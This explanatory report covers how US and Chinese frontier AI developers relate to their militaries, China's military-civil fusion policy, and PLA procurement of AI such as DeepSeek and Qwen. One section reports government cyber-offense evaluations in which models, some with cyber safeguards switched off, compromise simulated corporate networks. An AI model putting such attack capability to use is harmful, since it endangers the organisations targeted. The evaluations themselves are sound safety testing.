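# Commercial AI Developers, Their Governments and the Military Race Between the United States and China

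## What connects commercial AI developers to the military contest between the United States and China?

Commercial AI developers are companies that train AI models and sell access to them, mostly to businesses and the public. Frontier developers are those whose models are among the most capable overall. In the United States they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others, and in China they include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and a few others. The two countries are military rivals, and the armed forces of both want these companies' models. The US Department of Defense, or the Pentagon, buys access by contract. China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), which answers to the Communist Party, draws on civilian firms under military-civil fusion, a policy of joining the civilian and defence economies so that each can use the other's technology, people and facilities.

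In June 2026 the Pentagon put Alibaba, the search company Baidu and the carmaker BYD on its list of Chinese military companies. Asia Times pointed out that the Pentagon was itself relying increasingly on American technology companies for military AI.

### Why companies build the models

The cost of advanced AI is the main reason commercial developers are connected to the military contest. Each step in capability takes several times the computing power of the last. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023 and about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, some 24 times as many, though it labels the second figure speculative. A handful of firms, most of them American, have the chips for such training runs. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank cited in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down,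 what happens to Chinese AI?*, estimates that the top US developers have roughly 16 times the AI computing power of the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese firms rent abroad.

DeepSeek seemed to break this pattern in January 2025. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, DeepSeek claimed to have trained a rival to the best US models for $6 million, while American companies were spending tens of millions. But DeepSeek is also a company, and even a cheap training run requires people who know how to do it.

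Those people are few, and most of them work in the United States. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites research that found that 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at US institutions in 2019 were still at US institutions in 2025. 80,000 Hours reports that a growing share of top researchers with Chinese undergraduate degrees stay in China to work. These findings are compatible because the first covers people who had already left China and the second covers new graduates. Qian also says that pay at Chinese developers is about an eighth of the US level, and that DeepSeek's headcount at the end of 2025 was a twentieth of Anthropic's.

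A state has assets of its own, such as electricity and surveillance data, but they substitute poorly for chips and staff. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, yet Qian argues that the supply of advanced chips and memory is what limits Chinese computing power. Developers now make much of their progress in post-training, the later stage that teaches a model particular skills, and bulk surveillance records do not supply the specialised material it requires. A defence ministry that wanted its own model would have to find the chips and researchers itself, and fund the work without the civilian customers who help pay for a commercial developer's next model.

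### What armed forces want from a general model

Armed forces used AI long before these models existed, but each of the older systems was built for one job, such as picking out vehicles in drone footage. A defence contractor builds such a system to a military specification and may have no other customer for it. A general model learns from a huge body of text, code and images and then attempts whatever task the user describes, so the same model can summarise a hospital's records or an intelligence file. That makes it a dual-use technology, one with both civilian and military uses. Armed forces often use the same version as civilian customers, perhaps under different contract terms.

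Militaries also build general models into purpose-built software. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which grew out of the imagery programme Project Maven, included Anthropic's model Claude during the 2026 US operation against Iran. According to Noor Hammad of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, cited by Asia Times, the system sifted surveillance, satellite and radar data and enabled US forces to identify and strike 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That figure covers the whole system and does not measure Claude's contribution.

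The US Congressional Research Service, as cited by Asia Times, says US national-security agencies use Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning, cyber operations and modelling. Agencies collect far more intelligence than their analysts can read, and a model can translate, sort and summarise it. A model can also help planners check many options against distances, fuel and stocks. Armed forces also depend on a great deal of code, much of it old, and writing code is among the things these models do best.

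The largest models are less suited to controlling drones. They run in data centres, and a drone has to keep working when an enemy jams its link, so its onboard software is more likely to be small and purpose-built. A general model could still turn a commander's instruction into tasks for many aircraft. The Congressional Research Service did not know whether the Pentagon had used frontier models in fully autonomous weapons.

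The best public evidence is on cyber operations, because government institutes test AI models for these skills and publish the results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated attack on a company network that takes 32 steps from first access to full takeover and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. By July the most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps and finished six or seven attempts out of ten. Kimi K3, from China's Moonshot AI, averaged 17 steps and finished one attempt in ten, according to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), which tested it jointly with AISI.

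The simulated network was easy to attack because it had no active defenders, no penalty for tripping an alarm, and a route to compromise that its designers had planted. AISI then built a harder one with stronger security controls and no planted route. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, had solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that this does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. A military network would normally have such a team. Even so, cyber forces are usually short of skilled operators, so a model that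 does days of expert work unattended is useful to them well before it can beat the best defenders.

### Where the two countries stand at the end of 2026

The best Chinese models trail the best US models by roughly half a year, with measurements ranging from about two months to about eight. The leading US models are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the trained parameters, or weights, private and customers use the model through an interface the developer controls. Most leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. Comparing open and closed models is therefore roughly the same as comparing Chinese and US models, with exceptions such as Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max and an open-weight model from OpenAI.

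The latest measurement of how far open models trail closed ones dates from 3 December 2026. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who works on language models, counts the days between the release of an open model's weights and that of an earlier closed model with at least the same score. He uses one early version of a public index so that scores stay comparable. In his results, reported in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, most open models came out two to six months behind. The strongest, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days older. By 3 December Anthropic had moved ahead again with Fable 5.2.

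The gap looks wider on other tests. In late November, Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 47 on the current version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* notes that nearly every major Western developer ranked between them. A recent change to the index's tests had pushed Chinese models down somewhat. In April, CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier, but Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of only four months since January.

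Part of that spread may come from the choice of tests. A comparison on the forum LessWrong, *how far behind are open models*, found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models, which is almost twice as large on private ones. A developer can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not. Inc. Russia reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese shortfall in benchmark scores at about 3% in September, down from 9% in May. Such percentages are even harder to interpret, because when the best models all score near the top of a test, a few points can represent months of work.

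The cyber gap is more relevant for military purposes. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* later found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Tom's Hardware wrongly presented that figure as a gap in general intelligence. First impressions can also mislead. When Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, came out in June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described it as a match for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in agentic work, which means carrying out long tasks without supervision. On cyber attacks, AISI found it level with the older Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

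All these figures count from public release, but US developers often use their strongest models internally for months before selling them. ChinaTalk would add about two months to the US lead to account for this. It also estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow US developers so closely, mainly through distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. The military value of such a lead depends on how quickly an armed force can put a new model into service, and on whether one sees the contest as a race that one side wins permanently.

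### How a government can hold a developer

A government has at least seven channels through which it can influence a developer or bind it.

- Ownership: the state holds shares, anything from a whole state-owned enterprise to a golden share, a stake of often about 1% with special rights such as a board seat or a veto.
- Revenue: the state is a customer that the company cannot easily afford to lose.
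- Chips and energy: officials decide who may buy or rent advanced processors and which data centres get power.
- Law: statutes and orders can oblige a company to hand over data, serve the government first or hold back a product.
- Personnel: officials, officers or party members take posts in the company, and its staff take posts in government.
- Security and secrecy: clearances, classified work and protection from foreign spies tie the company to the agencies that provide them.
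- Use of the product: a military that runs a model on its own systems decides in practice what to do with it, whatever the developer's usage policy, its written rules for customers, permits.

A government can use some of these connections to influence a company it does not own, and one of them works across borders. In June 2026 the Trump administration was debating how Anthropic, a private company, should release its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios. Later that year the US Department of Commerce tightened the rules for Asian data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers. The US government held no stake in the Chinese developer Z.ai and bought nothing from it, but Z.ai reportedly delayed its releases because of the new rules, according to Tom's Hardware.

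### Supply, control and refusal

Whether a firm supplies the military, whether the state controls it, and whether it could refuse are separate questions, though arguments about these companies tend to merge them. The answers can differ for the same company. A state-owned arms maker supplies the military and has little ability to refuse. A private firm may supply the military simply because the contract pays, and another may be under tight state control but sell the military nothing.

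In November 2025, the Financial Times reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba gives the PLA customer data and AI services. Alibaba denies this and says it operates independently of the military, according to Asia Times. Even proof that Alibaba supplied the PLA would not show whether the company had a choice.

Anthropic supplied the Pentagon but refused to lift its limits on the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Trump administration responded in March 2026 by declaring the company a supply-chain risk. This designation is for suppliers found to endanger national-security systems, and it can shut them out of defence contracts. US forces nevertheless kept using Claude to choose bombing targets in Iran, according to an account cited by Asia Times.

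A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up in advance most of its power to refuse users. AISI notes that after release the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Moonshot AI, for example, has no technical means of stopping the PLA or the Pentagon from using Kimi K3, whatever the licence terms.

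## What is China's military-civil fusion, and how is it supposed to work?

Military-civil fusion (MCF) is the Chinese leadership's attempt to involve private firms and civilian universities in building military systems. For decades the PLA gave this work to a small group of state-owned arms makers. Although the PLA can download an open-weight model for free, someone still has to turn it into a system that works on a ship or in a command post. Chinese officials call civilian participation in military work *mincanjun* and the conversion of military technology to civilian use *junzhuanmin*.

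### From Deng's factories to Xi's commission

In 1978 Deng Xiaoping introduced "civil-military integration" (*junmin jiehe*), which encouraged state-owned defence companies to make civilian and dual-use goods, partly to help the economy and partly to make the companies more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced the strategy under the name "military-civil fusion" in 2007, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

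Neither leader changed much about who won the contracts. China had copied its arms industry from the Soviet Union, with state factories making what the state ordered, and a few conglomerates held monopolies and wanted to keep them. The PLA put few contracts out to open tender, so an outsider might never learn that one existed. It traditionally paid a weapon's cost plus a fixed percentage, so a maker that cut costs also cut its own profit. Corruption made this worse. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai write in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a report from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, that graft and familiarity seem to have kept top commanders buying from the state conglomerates even when a private firm may have had something better.

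Xi Jinping made MCF a national strategy in 2014–15, and in January 2017 he created a central party commission to run it, with himself as chairman. That October, the party added MCF to the list of strategies in its constitution, which binds party members but is not the national constitution.

AI was one of the early priorities of military-civil fusion. The government's 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan called for civilian and military AI to develop together, according to Singh's *China’s Military–Civil Fusion Innovation Ecosystem and Implications for India* (2026). The plan listed command decisions, simulations and wargaming, and advanced equipment as military applications. Singh sees three advantages for the PLA in using civilian AI. The PLA can adapt existing products faster than it can commission new ones, it pays less because a large civilian market has already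 covered much of the development cost, and it has more suppliers to choose from.

Kania and Laskai read the top leadership's attention to military-civil fusion as a sign of worry. If the earlier reforms had worked, Xi would have had less reason to set up a commission.

### The machinery

The commission plans and coordinates, with China's premier as a deputy chairman. Other agencies do the buying and licensing. The Equipment Development Department, which answers to the party's Central Military Commission, buys weapons. A civilian agency, the State Administration for Science, Technology and Industry for National Defence (SASTIND), regulates the defence industry. Provinces and cities do much of the rest, and Kania and Laskai found their policies inconsistent despite the talk of "top-level design".

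Until 2017, a civilian firm could need as many as four licences to join the defence supply chain. In October of that year, the Equipment Development Department merged two of them, which saved applicants about six months, according to *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2021) by Emily Weinstein, then a CSET researcher. Weinstein also describes a harder obstacle, which is that, according to Chinese critics of the system, a firm must hold a secrecy qualification (in effect, a security clearance for the whole company) for three years before it can apply for the other licences.

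The number of licensed private firms depends on which licence is counted. About 1,000 private companies held the certificate for developing or producing advanced weapons in 2016. A Chinese state think tank, using PLA data, said in 2019 that more than 2,300 had qualified for defence contracts, up from about 500 in 2013. Both figures miss some suppliers, because many kinds of military work need no special licence. Chinese experts estimated in 2019 that only 2% of private high-tech firms did any defence work, mostly in auxiliary roles, up from less than 1% in 2010.

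Since 2015, Chinese authorities have set up public platforms where firms can find military tenders and bid on them. These platforms are probably the most direct measure against closed bidding, though they cover only work the PLA is willing to advertise.

**Universities and laboratories.** The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees seven universities with old ties to the arms industry, known as the Seven Sons of National Defence. They include Beihang University, Harbin Institute of Technology and Northwestern Polytechnical University. Singh reports that in graduate employment data for 2019, six of the seven accounted for 16% of employed graduates but about 72% of those who joined the big defence companies. A defence scholarship gives 2,000 students a year 10,000 yuan each, then about $1,500, and in return they must work in the defence industry for at least five years. Applicants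 must support the party's leadership, and Weinstein notes that "anti-Party" remarks count as a breach of contract.

Chinese universities also own companies, some of which make military products. Northwestern Polytechnical had ten wholly owned subsidiaries when Weinstein testified. A company under Tsinghua University's holding group turned the university's research into products, including command-and-control equipment. It paid no value-added tax on designated military sales.

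Civilian companies enter the same network through joint laboratories. Baidu set one up with China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned maker of military electronics, and their work reportedly included AI for command and control. Industry alliances are looser. A ministry, military body or state firm brings together companies and universities in one field, and the members share research and look for partners.

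**Investment funds.** By early 2021 China had more than 35 funds for military-civil fusion companies, with a combined target of about $68.5 billion. The national fund, set up in 2018, had a planned size of 150 billion yuan, and its shareholders included the finance ministry and most of the large arms conglomerates. These totals are a poor measure of what start-ups received. Kania and Laskai found some evidence that funds left money unspent or claimed more than they had raised. They also wondered whether some funds simply passed money back to the state arms industry, which is a reasonable worry given the national fund's shareholders.

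Local zones called "demonstration bases" put laboratories, arms makers, private firms and investors in one place. The best known is at Mianyang in Sichuan, which also has China's main nuclear weapons laboratory. Tianjin has an AI centre of this type that works with the PLA's Academy of Military Science.

Less technology has moved from the military to civilian firms than in the other direction. In 2017 the defence patent office declassified 2,346 patents for civilian use, but a 2019 Chinese analysis found that only 15% of defence research results reached the market, compared with 50 to 60% in developed countries.

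### A start-up's route to a first contract

Foreign investment disqualifies a Chinese company from the licences for sensitive military work, and money from Hong Kong or Macau counts as foreign. If a start-up in Chengdu that makes software for finding ships in satellite images had taken early money from a Hong Kong fund, its founder would have to buy out the fund or hope for an exception. Officials can make exceptions for especially valuable companies, but they often seem reluctant to. The cybersecurity company Qihoo 360 gave up its listing on the New York Stock Exchange and relisted in China, apparently to prove its loyalty.

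If the founders have only Chinese funding, the licences they need depend on what they sell. If the PLA wants a general image-analysis tool, the company may need no weapons licence and can bid immediately. If the software will guide a missile, the company needs the full set of licences, and the three-year secrecy rule applies. A firm that began the three-year wait when GPT-4 came out in March 2023 could have applied for its other licences in March 2026, several generations of models later. Meanwhile, it would have had to pay for secure premises and procedures without any licensed military income to cover them.

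I think many founders with civilian customers would give up at this point, because civilian work often pays more and sooner.

 Slow military procurement puts off private firms in general, according to the Chinese sources Weinstein cites.

The company could instead work under somebody else's licence. An arms conglomerate or a Seven Sons laboratory wins the contract and brings the start-up in as a junior partner. Duan Xiaojun, who runs the drone maker Lingkong Technologies, said in 2019 that military companies had been approaching his firm about working together. The start-up gets paid and gains experience, but the larger partner keeps the relationship with the PLA and may also learn how the software works. Chinese rules on who owns jointly developed technology were still unsettled in 2021, and Kania and Laskai doubted that Chinese law could protect a small firm if a state-owned partner took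 its technology.

If the founders bid alone, they find a tender on a public site and compete against state firms and university laboratories. They may have a reasonable chance of winning. In the AI-related award notices that McFaul and colleagues collected for 2023 and 2024, companies that reported no state ownership won about as often as state-owned ones. But the notices list only the three most competitive bidders, so the comparison leaves out weaker ones.

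A first contract is likely to be small. Its main value is that delivering on a public contract can give a company access to invitation-only and sole-source work, where margins are often better than in the civilian market. Registered suppliers can also receive government subsidies.

Some private firms have entered the military market. Kania and Laskai name drones, robotics, launch vehicles and small satellites as the fields where MCF had produced results by 2021. In 2019 the private company Ziyan exhibited armed drones that it claimed could fly in swarms and use AI to pick and attack targets. Because this was the manufacturer's own claim, it is better evidence of a private firm's interest in the military market than of what the drones could do.

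Xi has attacked corruption more directly than the other old weaknesses, and his campaign has reached the procurement system. In 2024 the party expelled Li Shangfu, a former defence minister who had earlier run the Equipment Development Department, for bribery. Removing corrupt buyers should help outside firms, although officials who have seen their superiors punished may prefer the safety of a familiar state supplier. The monopolies have proved more durable, and Kania and Laskai thought Xi had essentially given up on reforming the large state-owned enterprises.

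### What China borrowed from the United States

Chinese planners took many of these ideas from the United States. They have studied the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, and the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology. Chinese scholars also use the phrase "military-civil fusion" for the American system, and many think fusion has gone further in the United States than anywhere else.

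Some Chinese programmes closely copy American ones. Like DARPA, which runs prize competitions, the Equipment Development Department directed a competition on machine reading for military intelligence, with Baidu and the speech-recognition company iFlytek as co-organisers. The Central Military Commission's science and technology arm set up a "rapid-response small group" in Shenzhen, China's electronics hub, to find commercial technology the PLA could use. Kania and Laskai compare its mission to the Defense Innovation Unit's.

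They argue that China cannot easily copy the legal protection that lets an American company work with the government without fear of losing its technology. They also think US officials who condemn military-civil fusion itself risk being called hypocrites, because much of it resembles American practice.

### Why the term has become less common

Beijing now uses the phrase "military-civil fusion" less often in public. McFaul and colleagues say the reasons are unclear but the goals for the defence sector have not changed. One plausible reason is that by 2020 US officials were using the phrase to justify visa bans and other restrictions, so a company or university that advertised its part in military-civil fusion gave them evidence to use against it.

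Officials now speak of an "integrated national strategic system and capabilities" instead of MCF. Xi had already used a close variant of the phrase in his report to the party congress of October 2017. Singh explains it as a national framework that ties economic development, innovation and defence together so that the state can mobilise civilian and military resources as one. Weinstein treats a similar phrase as the ultimate goal of MCF, which would make MCF the method for reaching it. The party leadership used the phrase again in October 2025, when it set out its priorities for the 2026–2030 five-year plan.

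A count of how often "military-civil fusion" appears in official documents is therefore a poor guide to whether the policy is fading.

### The dispute over what it means

In May 2020 the Trump administration barred certain Chinese students and researchers from entering the United States if they had links to institutions involved in military-civil fusion. Its order defined the strategy as actions "to acquire and divert foreign technologies". Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, said Chinese companies and researchers had to share technology with the military under penalty of law.

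Kania and Laskai thought this definition described technology transfer rather than MCF. Technology transfer, legal or not, can feed MCF, but much of it runs through people and firms with no visible link to the policy. MCF itself is mostly an effort to get Chinese institutions that work poorly together to cooperate. They found no law that made participation compulsory, and a draft law to promote MCF had stalled. Several hundred Chinese universities take military money, teach military students or do defence research, so a visa ban based on MCF can exclude many harmless applicants and still admit someone from an unconnected laboratory who intends to steal technology.

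In an article that followed the report, CNAS (2021) acknowledged that Chinese companies had several times acquired sensitive technology and secretly passed it to the military.

Weinstein worried more about complacency. Her February 2021 Foreign Policy article, *Don't Underestimate China's Military-Civil Fusion Efforts*, opened with a Reuters report that the genomics company BGI was working with the Chinese military. It also cited a former CIA official who said that Chinese technology companies help the security services whenever the services need it. She wrote that if this was an incomplete strategy, a successful one could be catastrophic for the United States and its allies. In her testimony the following month, she argued that it is more useful to watch such a large undertaking for signs of progress than for completion.

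The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Weinstein accepts that MCF was at an early stage and that private participation had been slow. Kania and Laskai accept that the Chinese state can force a particular company to hand over a particular technology. They disagree about how useful that power is. A company can surrender a database in a day, but a modern weapon has tens of thousands of components from thousands of suppliers, and the state cannot coerce all of them into working well together. AI falls between these two cases. An engineer can copy a model's weights quickly, but fitting the model to military data and keeping it up to date take continuing help from people who know it.

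The disagreement also comes partly from what each side focuses on. Bitzinger, Evron and Yang (2021) observe in *China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* that reports in China emphasise the benefits to the defence industry and the PLA, while Western analysts worry mainly about stronger Chinese forces and the transfer of dual-use technology.

Later assessments tend to take MCF seriously. By April 2023, Kania (2023), in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, was telling Congress's US-China commission that MCF was a consequential part of Beijing's strategy to catch up with and surpass the United States, and that AI was among the fields where it might matter most. *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy* (Lee, 2025), a study by a US officer, credits MCF with speeding up the PLA's modernisation. MCF's effect is hard to isolate, though, because private AI companies have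 multiplied in China for commercial reasons, and some would have sought military customers without any MCF commission or fund. McFaul and colleagues found many such companies among the PLA's AI suppliers but could not say whether MCF was the reason.

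## How much commercial AI does the Chinese military buy and use?

The PLA buys AI from hundreds of private companies, mostly through small contracts, while state-owned arms makers still earn most of the money. Nearly all the public evidence comes from documents such as the PLA's procurement notices and contract awards, and the patents and papers of researchers who work with it. These show a fair amount about what officers want and whom they pay, but little about whether the products work or how much military units use them.

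### Counting the contracts

McFaul and colleagues counted 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024, and believe theirs is the largest public count. Award notices name the product and the winner, and about three-quarters of these also give a price. The buyer was usually the PLA and occasionally a state arms maker.

To find the notices, the researchers searched a much larger set of procurement documents for Chinese terms such as "neural network" and "swarm". They then checked each result's project title for words from a second list, and separately gave the notice to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, with a written definition of an AI-related purchase. If both checks gave the same answer, the researchers accepted it; otherwise, a person read the notice and decided. They used the same model to extract prices, winners and bids, and checked a sample by hand.

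The definition is broad, covering anything that may involve AI software, hardware that could run it, or the collection, processing or labelling of data, except medical systems. The title keywords include ordinary words such as "data", "server" and "simulation". The total therefore mixes target-recognition software with databases and computers, and purchases of language models must be a small part of it.

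The 2,090 notices that list prices total $535.5 million over two years. China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its armed forces, so the disclosed AI contracts account for about a thousandth of that or less. Actual AI spending is higher, because the PLA does not publish its classified purchases, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

The number of notices grew from 1,039 in May–December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. McFaul and colleagues report a 16% increase, but their figures give 20%. The disclosed value grew by 12.5%, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million. They compare only these months because a batch of notices from January to April 2023 is missing, and they draw no firm conclusions about the trend. The number of notices could also have risen because the PLA advertised more of its purchases, as its procurement reforms intended.

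### Why most suppliers are private but state firms lead

The notices list 1,560 winners, and 1,222 of them won only one contract. The researchers studied the other 338 closely and sorted them into three groups by how each describes itself. A state-owned enterprise is a company that reports state ownership. A research institution is a university or laboratory that no state-owned enterprise oversees. A nontraditional vendor is a company that reports no state ownership.

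| Group | Suppliers | Contracts | Disclosed value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

(The 40 state firms are what remains of the 338 after subtracting the other two groups. The 410 contracts are an estimate from the state firms' total, their average and the share of their contracts without a price.)

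Nontraditional vendors make up 72% of these suppliers and won nearly half the contracts, but they received only 26% of the disclosed money. State-owned enterprises make up 12% of the suppliers and received 63%. A typical state firm won about three times as many contracts as a typical private one, and each contract was worth more than four times as much. State firms received an average of about $6.1 million each, compared with $415,000 for private firms. About a fifth of the contracts in each group lack prices, so the missing data does little to skew the comparison.

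The counting method also makes state suppliers look fewer than they are. The researchers credited a subsidiary's contracts to its parent, so the military-electronics maker CETC, with its dozens of research institutes, counts as one supplier. Before this step, 439 organisations had won at least two contracts. If all the merged organisations were state or university bodies, counting them separately would lower the private share of suppliers from 72% to about 55%.

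The 1,222 one-time winners received about $148 million in total, and nobody has sorted them by ownership. Many are probably small private companies. Even if all of them were private, the private total would be about $249 million, only slightly more than the state firms' $243 million.

The organisations that won the most contracts were mostly traditional suppliers. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the main state research organisation, won 92 through its institutes, and CETC won 90. Of the 15 organisations with the most contracts, 11 were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties. Only one nontraditional vendor won as many as 20.

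Most of the private suppliers are small and young. Two-thirds opened after 2010, and in 208 of the 243, shareholders have committed less than $10 million in capital. PIESAT, one of the more successful, sells software for processing satellite images and received $572,622 for a data-analysis and AI system. JOUAV, a drone maker in Chengdu, won 12 contracts, mostly for drones and related equipment. None of the private suppliers that McFaul and colleagues profile is a frontier developer such as Alibaba or DeepSeek.

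Civilian universities also won contracts, and not only for basic research. Tsinghua University won seven, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. East China Normal University won five, although an Australian think tank that tracks Chinese universities' defence ties had rated it low-risk.

Seventy-three of the private suppliers were founded in 2015–2017, when Xi was turning military-civil fusion into a national strategy. But McFaul and colleagues do not attribute the trend to the policy, and award notices cannot show which of these firms would have sold to the PLA without it.

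### Who owns iFlytek Digital?

The private supplier with 20 contracts is iFlytek Digital. Its work for the PLA includes a speech-processing and translation system and a tool to help commanders make decisions. It was a subsidiary of iFlytek, the speech-recognition company that helped build China's mass voice-monitoring system, until iFlytek reportedly sold its stake in 2021. The new ownership ultimately benefited iFlytek executives.

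iFlytek itself has links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. McFaul and colleagues nevertheless class iFlytek Digital as a nontraditional vendor, because it does not describe itself as belonging to a state firm or a research institution. They applied their rule correctly, but few people would call the result an ordinary private company.

Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker that won six contracts, also counts as nontraditional despite its ties to the state. Its founder had been a deputy director at the state conglomerate AVIC's aircraft design institute in Chengdu, where he helped design fighter jets. The company later took large investments from the governments of Fujian and Guangxi.

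McFaul and colleagues say that many of their nontraditional vendors almost certainly have indirect, informal or hidden ties to the state, so the 243 is better read as an upper limit on the number of truly private suppliers in the group. Neither company is one of the old conglomerates, whoever holds the shares, so state ties matter much less to whether the PLA buys from outside the old arms industry than to whether such a company could turn the PLA down.

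### What the PLA asks for

The PLA describes products in more detail in its requests for proposals, which it posts before it chooses a supplier. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years. They sorted the requests with the same combination of keywords and GPT-4.1 mini, then read a large subset themselves. They focused on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and largely left robotics and autonomous vehicles for later studies.

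Many of the requests are for software that helps officers make decisions. One buyer wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another wanted to predict how certain kinds of events would develop, and several wanted systems that gather news and other public data for such forecasts. All armed forces have an interest in these tools, but Probasco and colleagues think the PLA has an extra reason to want them, because its leaders do not trust their own officers' judgement.

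The PLA's targeting requests cover land, sea, air and space. It wanted software to recognise submarines from sonar, track moving targets by combining drone and satellite images, and work out the orbit and orientation of satellites. Probasco and colleagues see a persistent effort to find US ships and submarines, which would be among the main threats to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

The requests also include tools for deception. One buyer wanted a library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages, with software to replace faces in videos and generate synthetic scenes. Another wanted portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet. The PLA also wants to detect other people's fakes, and one buyer requested four detection models and three datasets to test them on.

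Much of the rest is more mundane. One order for base security included over 1,000 cameras, more than 250 drones and over 130 pairs of translation glasses. Other buyers wanted to translate Ukrainian documents, predict fog at sea, or check phones for signs of gambling. The phones may belong to the PLA's own personnel, though the wording is often unclear.

None of the requests was for a major weapon. Most had small budgets, and many required the supplier to finish within three to six months. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the PLA is trying many cheap ideas and may expect many to fail. That is a sensible way to buy software, and much faster than the licensing system for sensitive work described earlier.

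Many requests also required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which excludes some of the newest firms. The PLA has asked for models from DeepSeek, which was founded in 2023. Probasco and colleagues conclude from this that the rule cannot be universal, but an older company can install DeepSeek's model and bid under its own name.

The ratio of 2,857 awards to 9,000 requests, about a third, is also not the share of requests that succeed. The PLA may announce that it intends to buy something and later publish a tender for the same project, which gives two documents for one purchase. Some awards are never made public, and others go to a single supplier without competition. The study does not count requests by type of technology, because many were too vague or covered several types at once.

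Outsiders cannot easily check the work either. The original requests are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues omit references to individual documents because of their sensitivity, although they invite readers to contact them. When they could not tell whether a project used AI, they often included it. Their study is a good guide to the range of the PLA's interests but is less useful for estimating how much AI the PLA is buying.

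### DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM

The frontier developers appear in military procurement mainly because other companies install their models. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (October 2025) found that the PLA explicitly requested tools based on DeepSeek in dozens of procurement documents over six months. Private companies won most of the contracts to build these tools.

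One of the biggest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company from a coal-mining region. Its defence contracts are worth tens of millions of yuan (several million dollars), and all are for hardware. The company's computers run mainly on Huawei processors, although the PLA still seeks Nvidia chips. So when the PLA pays for "DeepSeek", much of the money may go to whoever supplies and installs the machines. The model's weights are free to download, so the PLA's spending is a poor measure of how much it uses the model.

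Reuters did its own review of several hundred papers, patents and procurement records that month. It saw a dozen tenders from 2025 that indicated use of DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. It could not verify all the tenders that the Jamestown Foundation had found, or a Jamestown researcher's finding that the PLA was turning more often to contractors who claim to use only Chinese hardware.

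The twelve-to-one ratio in the tenders is better evidence of which name officers preferred in 2025, when DeepSeek was the pride of the Chinese technology industry, than of how much the PLA uses each company's models. A unit can download Alibaba's Qwen without a tender, and a contractor can build it into a product without the buyer naming it. DeepSeek has also built several of its smaller models on Qwen, so a unit that orders a small DeepSeek model may be running a modified version of Qwen.

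A US State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. DeepSeek did not respond to questions about the claim. The tenders cannot show whether the claim is true, because a contractor can supply DeepSeek's model without DeepSeek knowing.

More recent records suggest that the PLA is interested in several developers. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on Chinese models. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), the committees found an October 2024 notice in which the PLA sought Z.ai's GLM models for a military office network. In January 2026, the PLA was looking for servers that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system.

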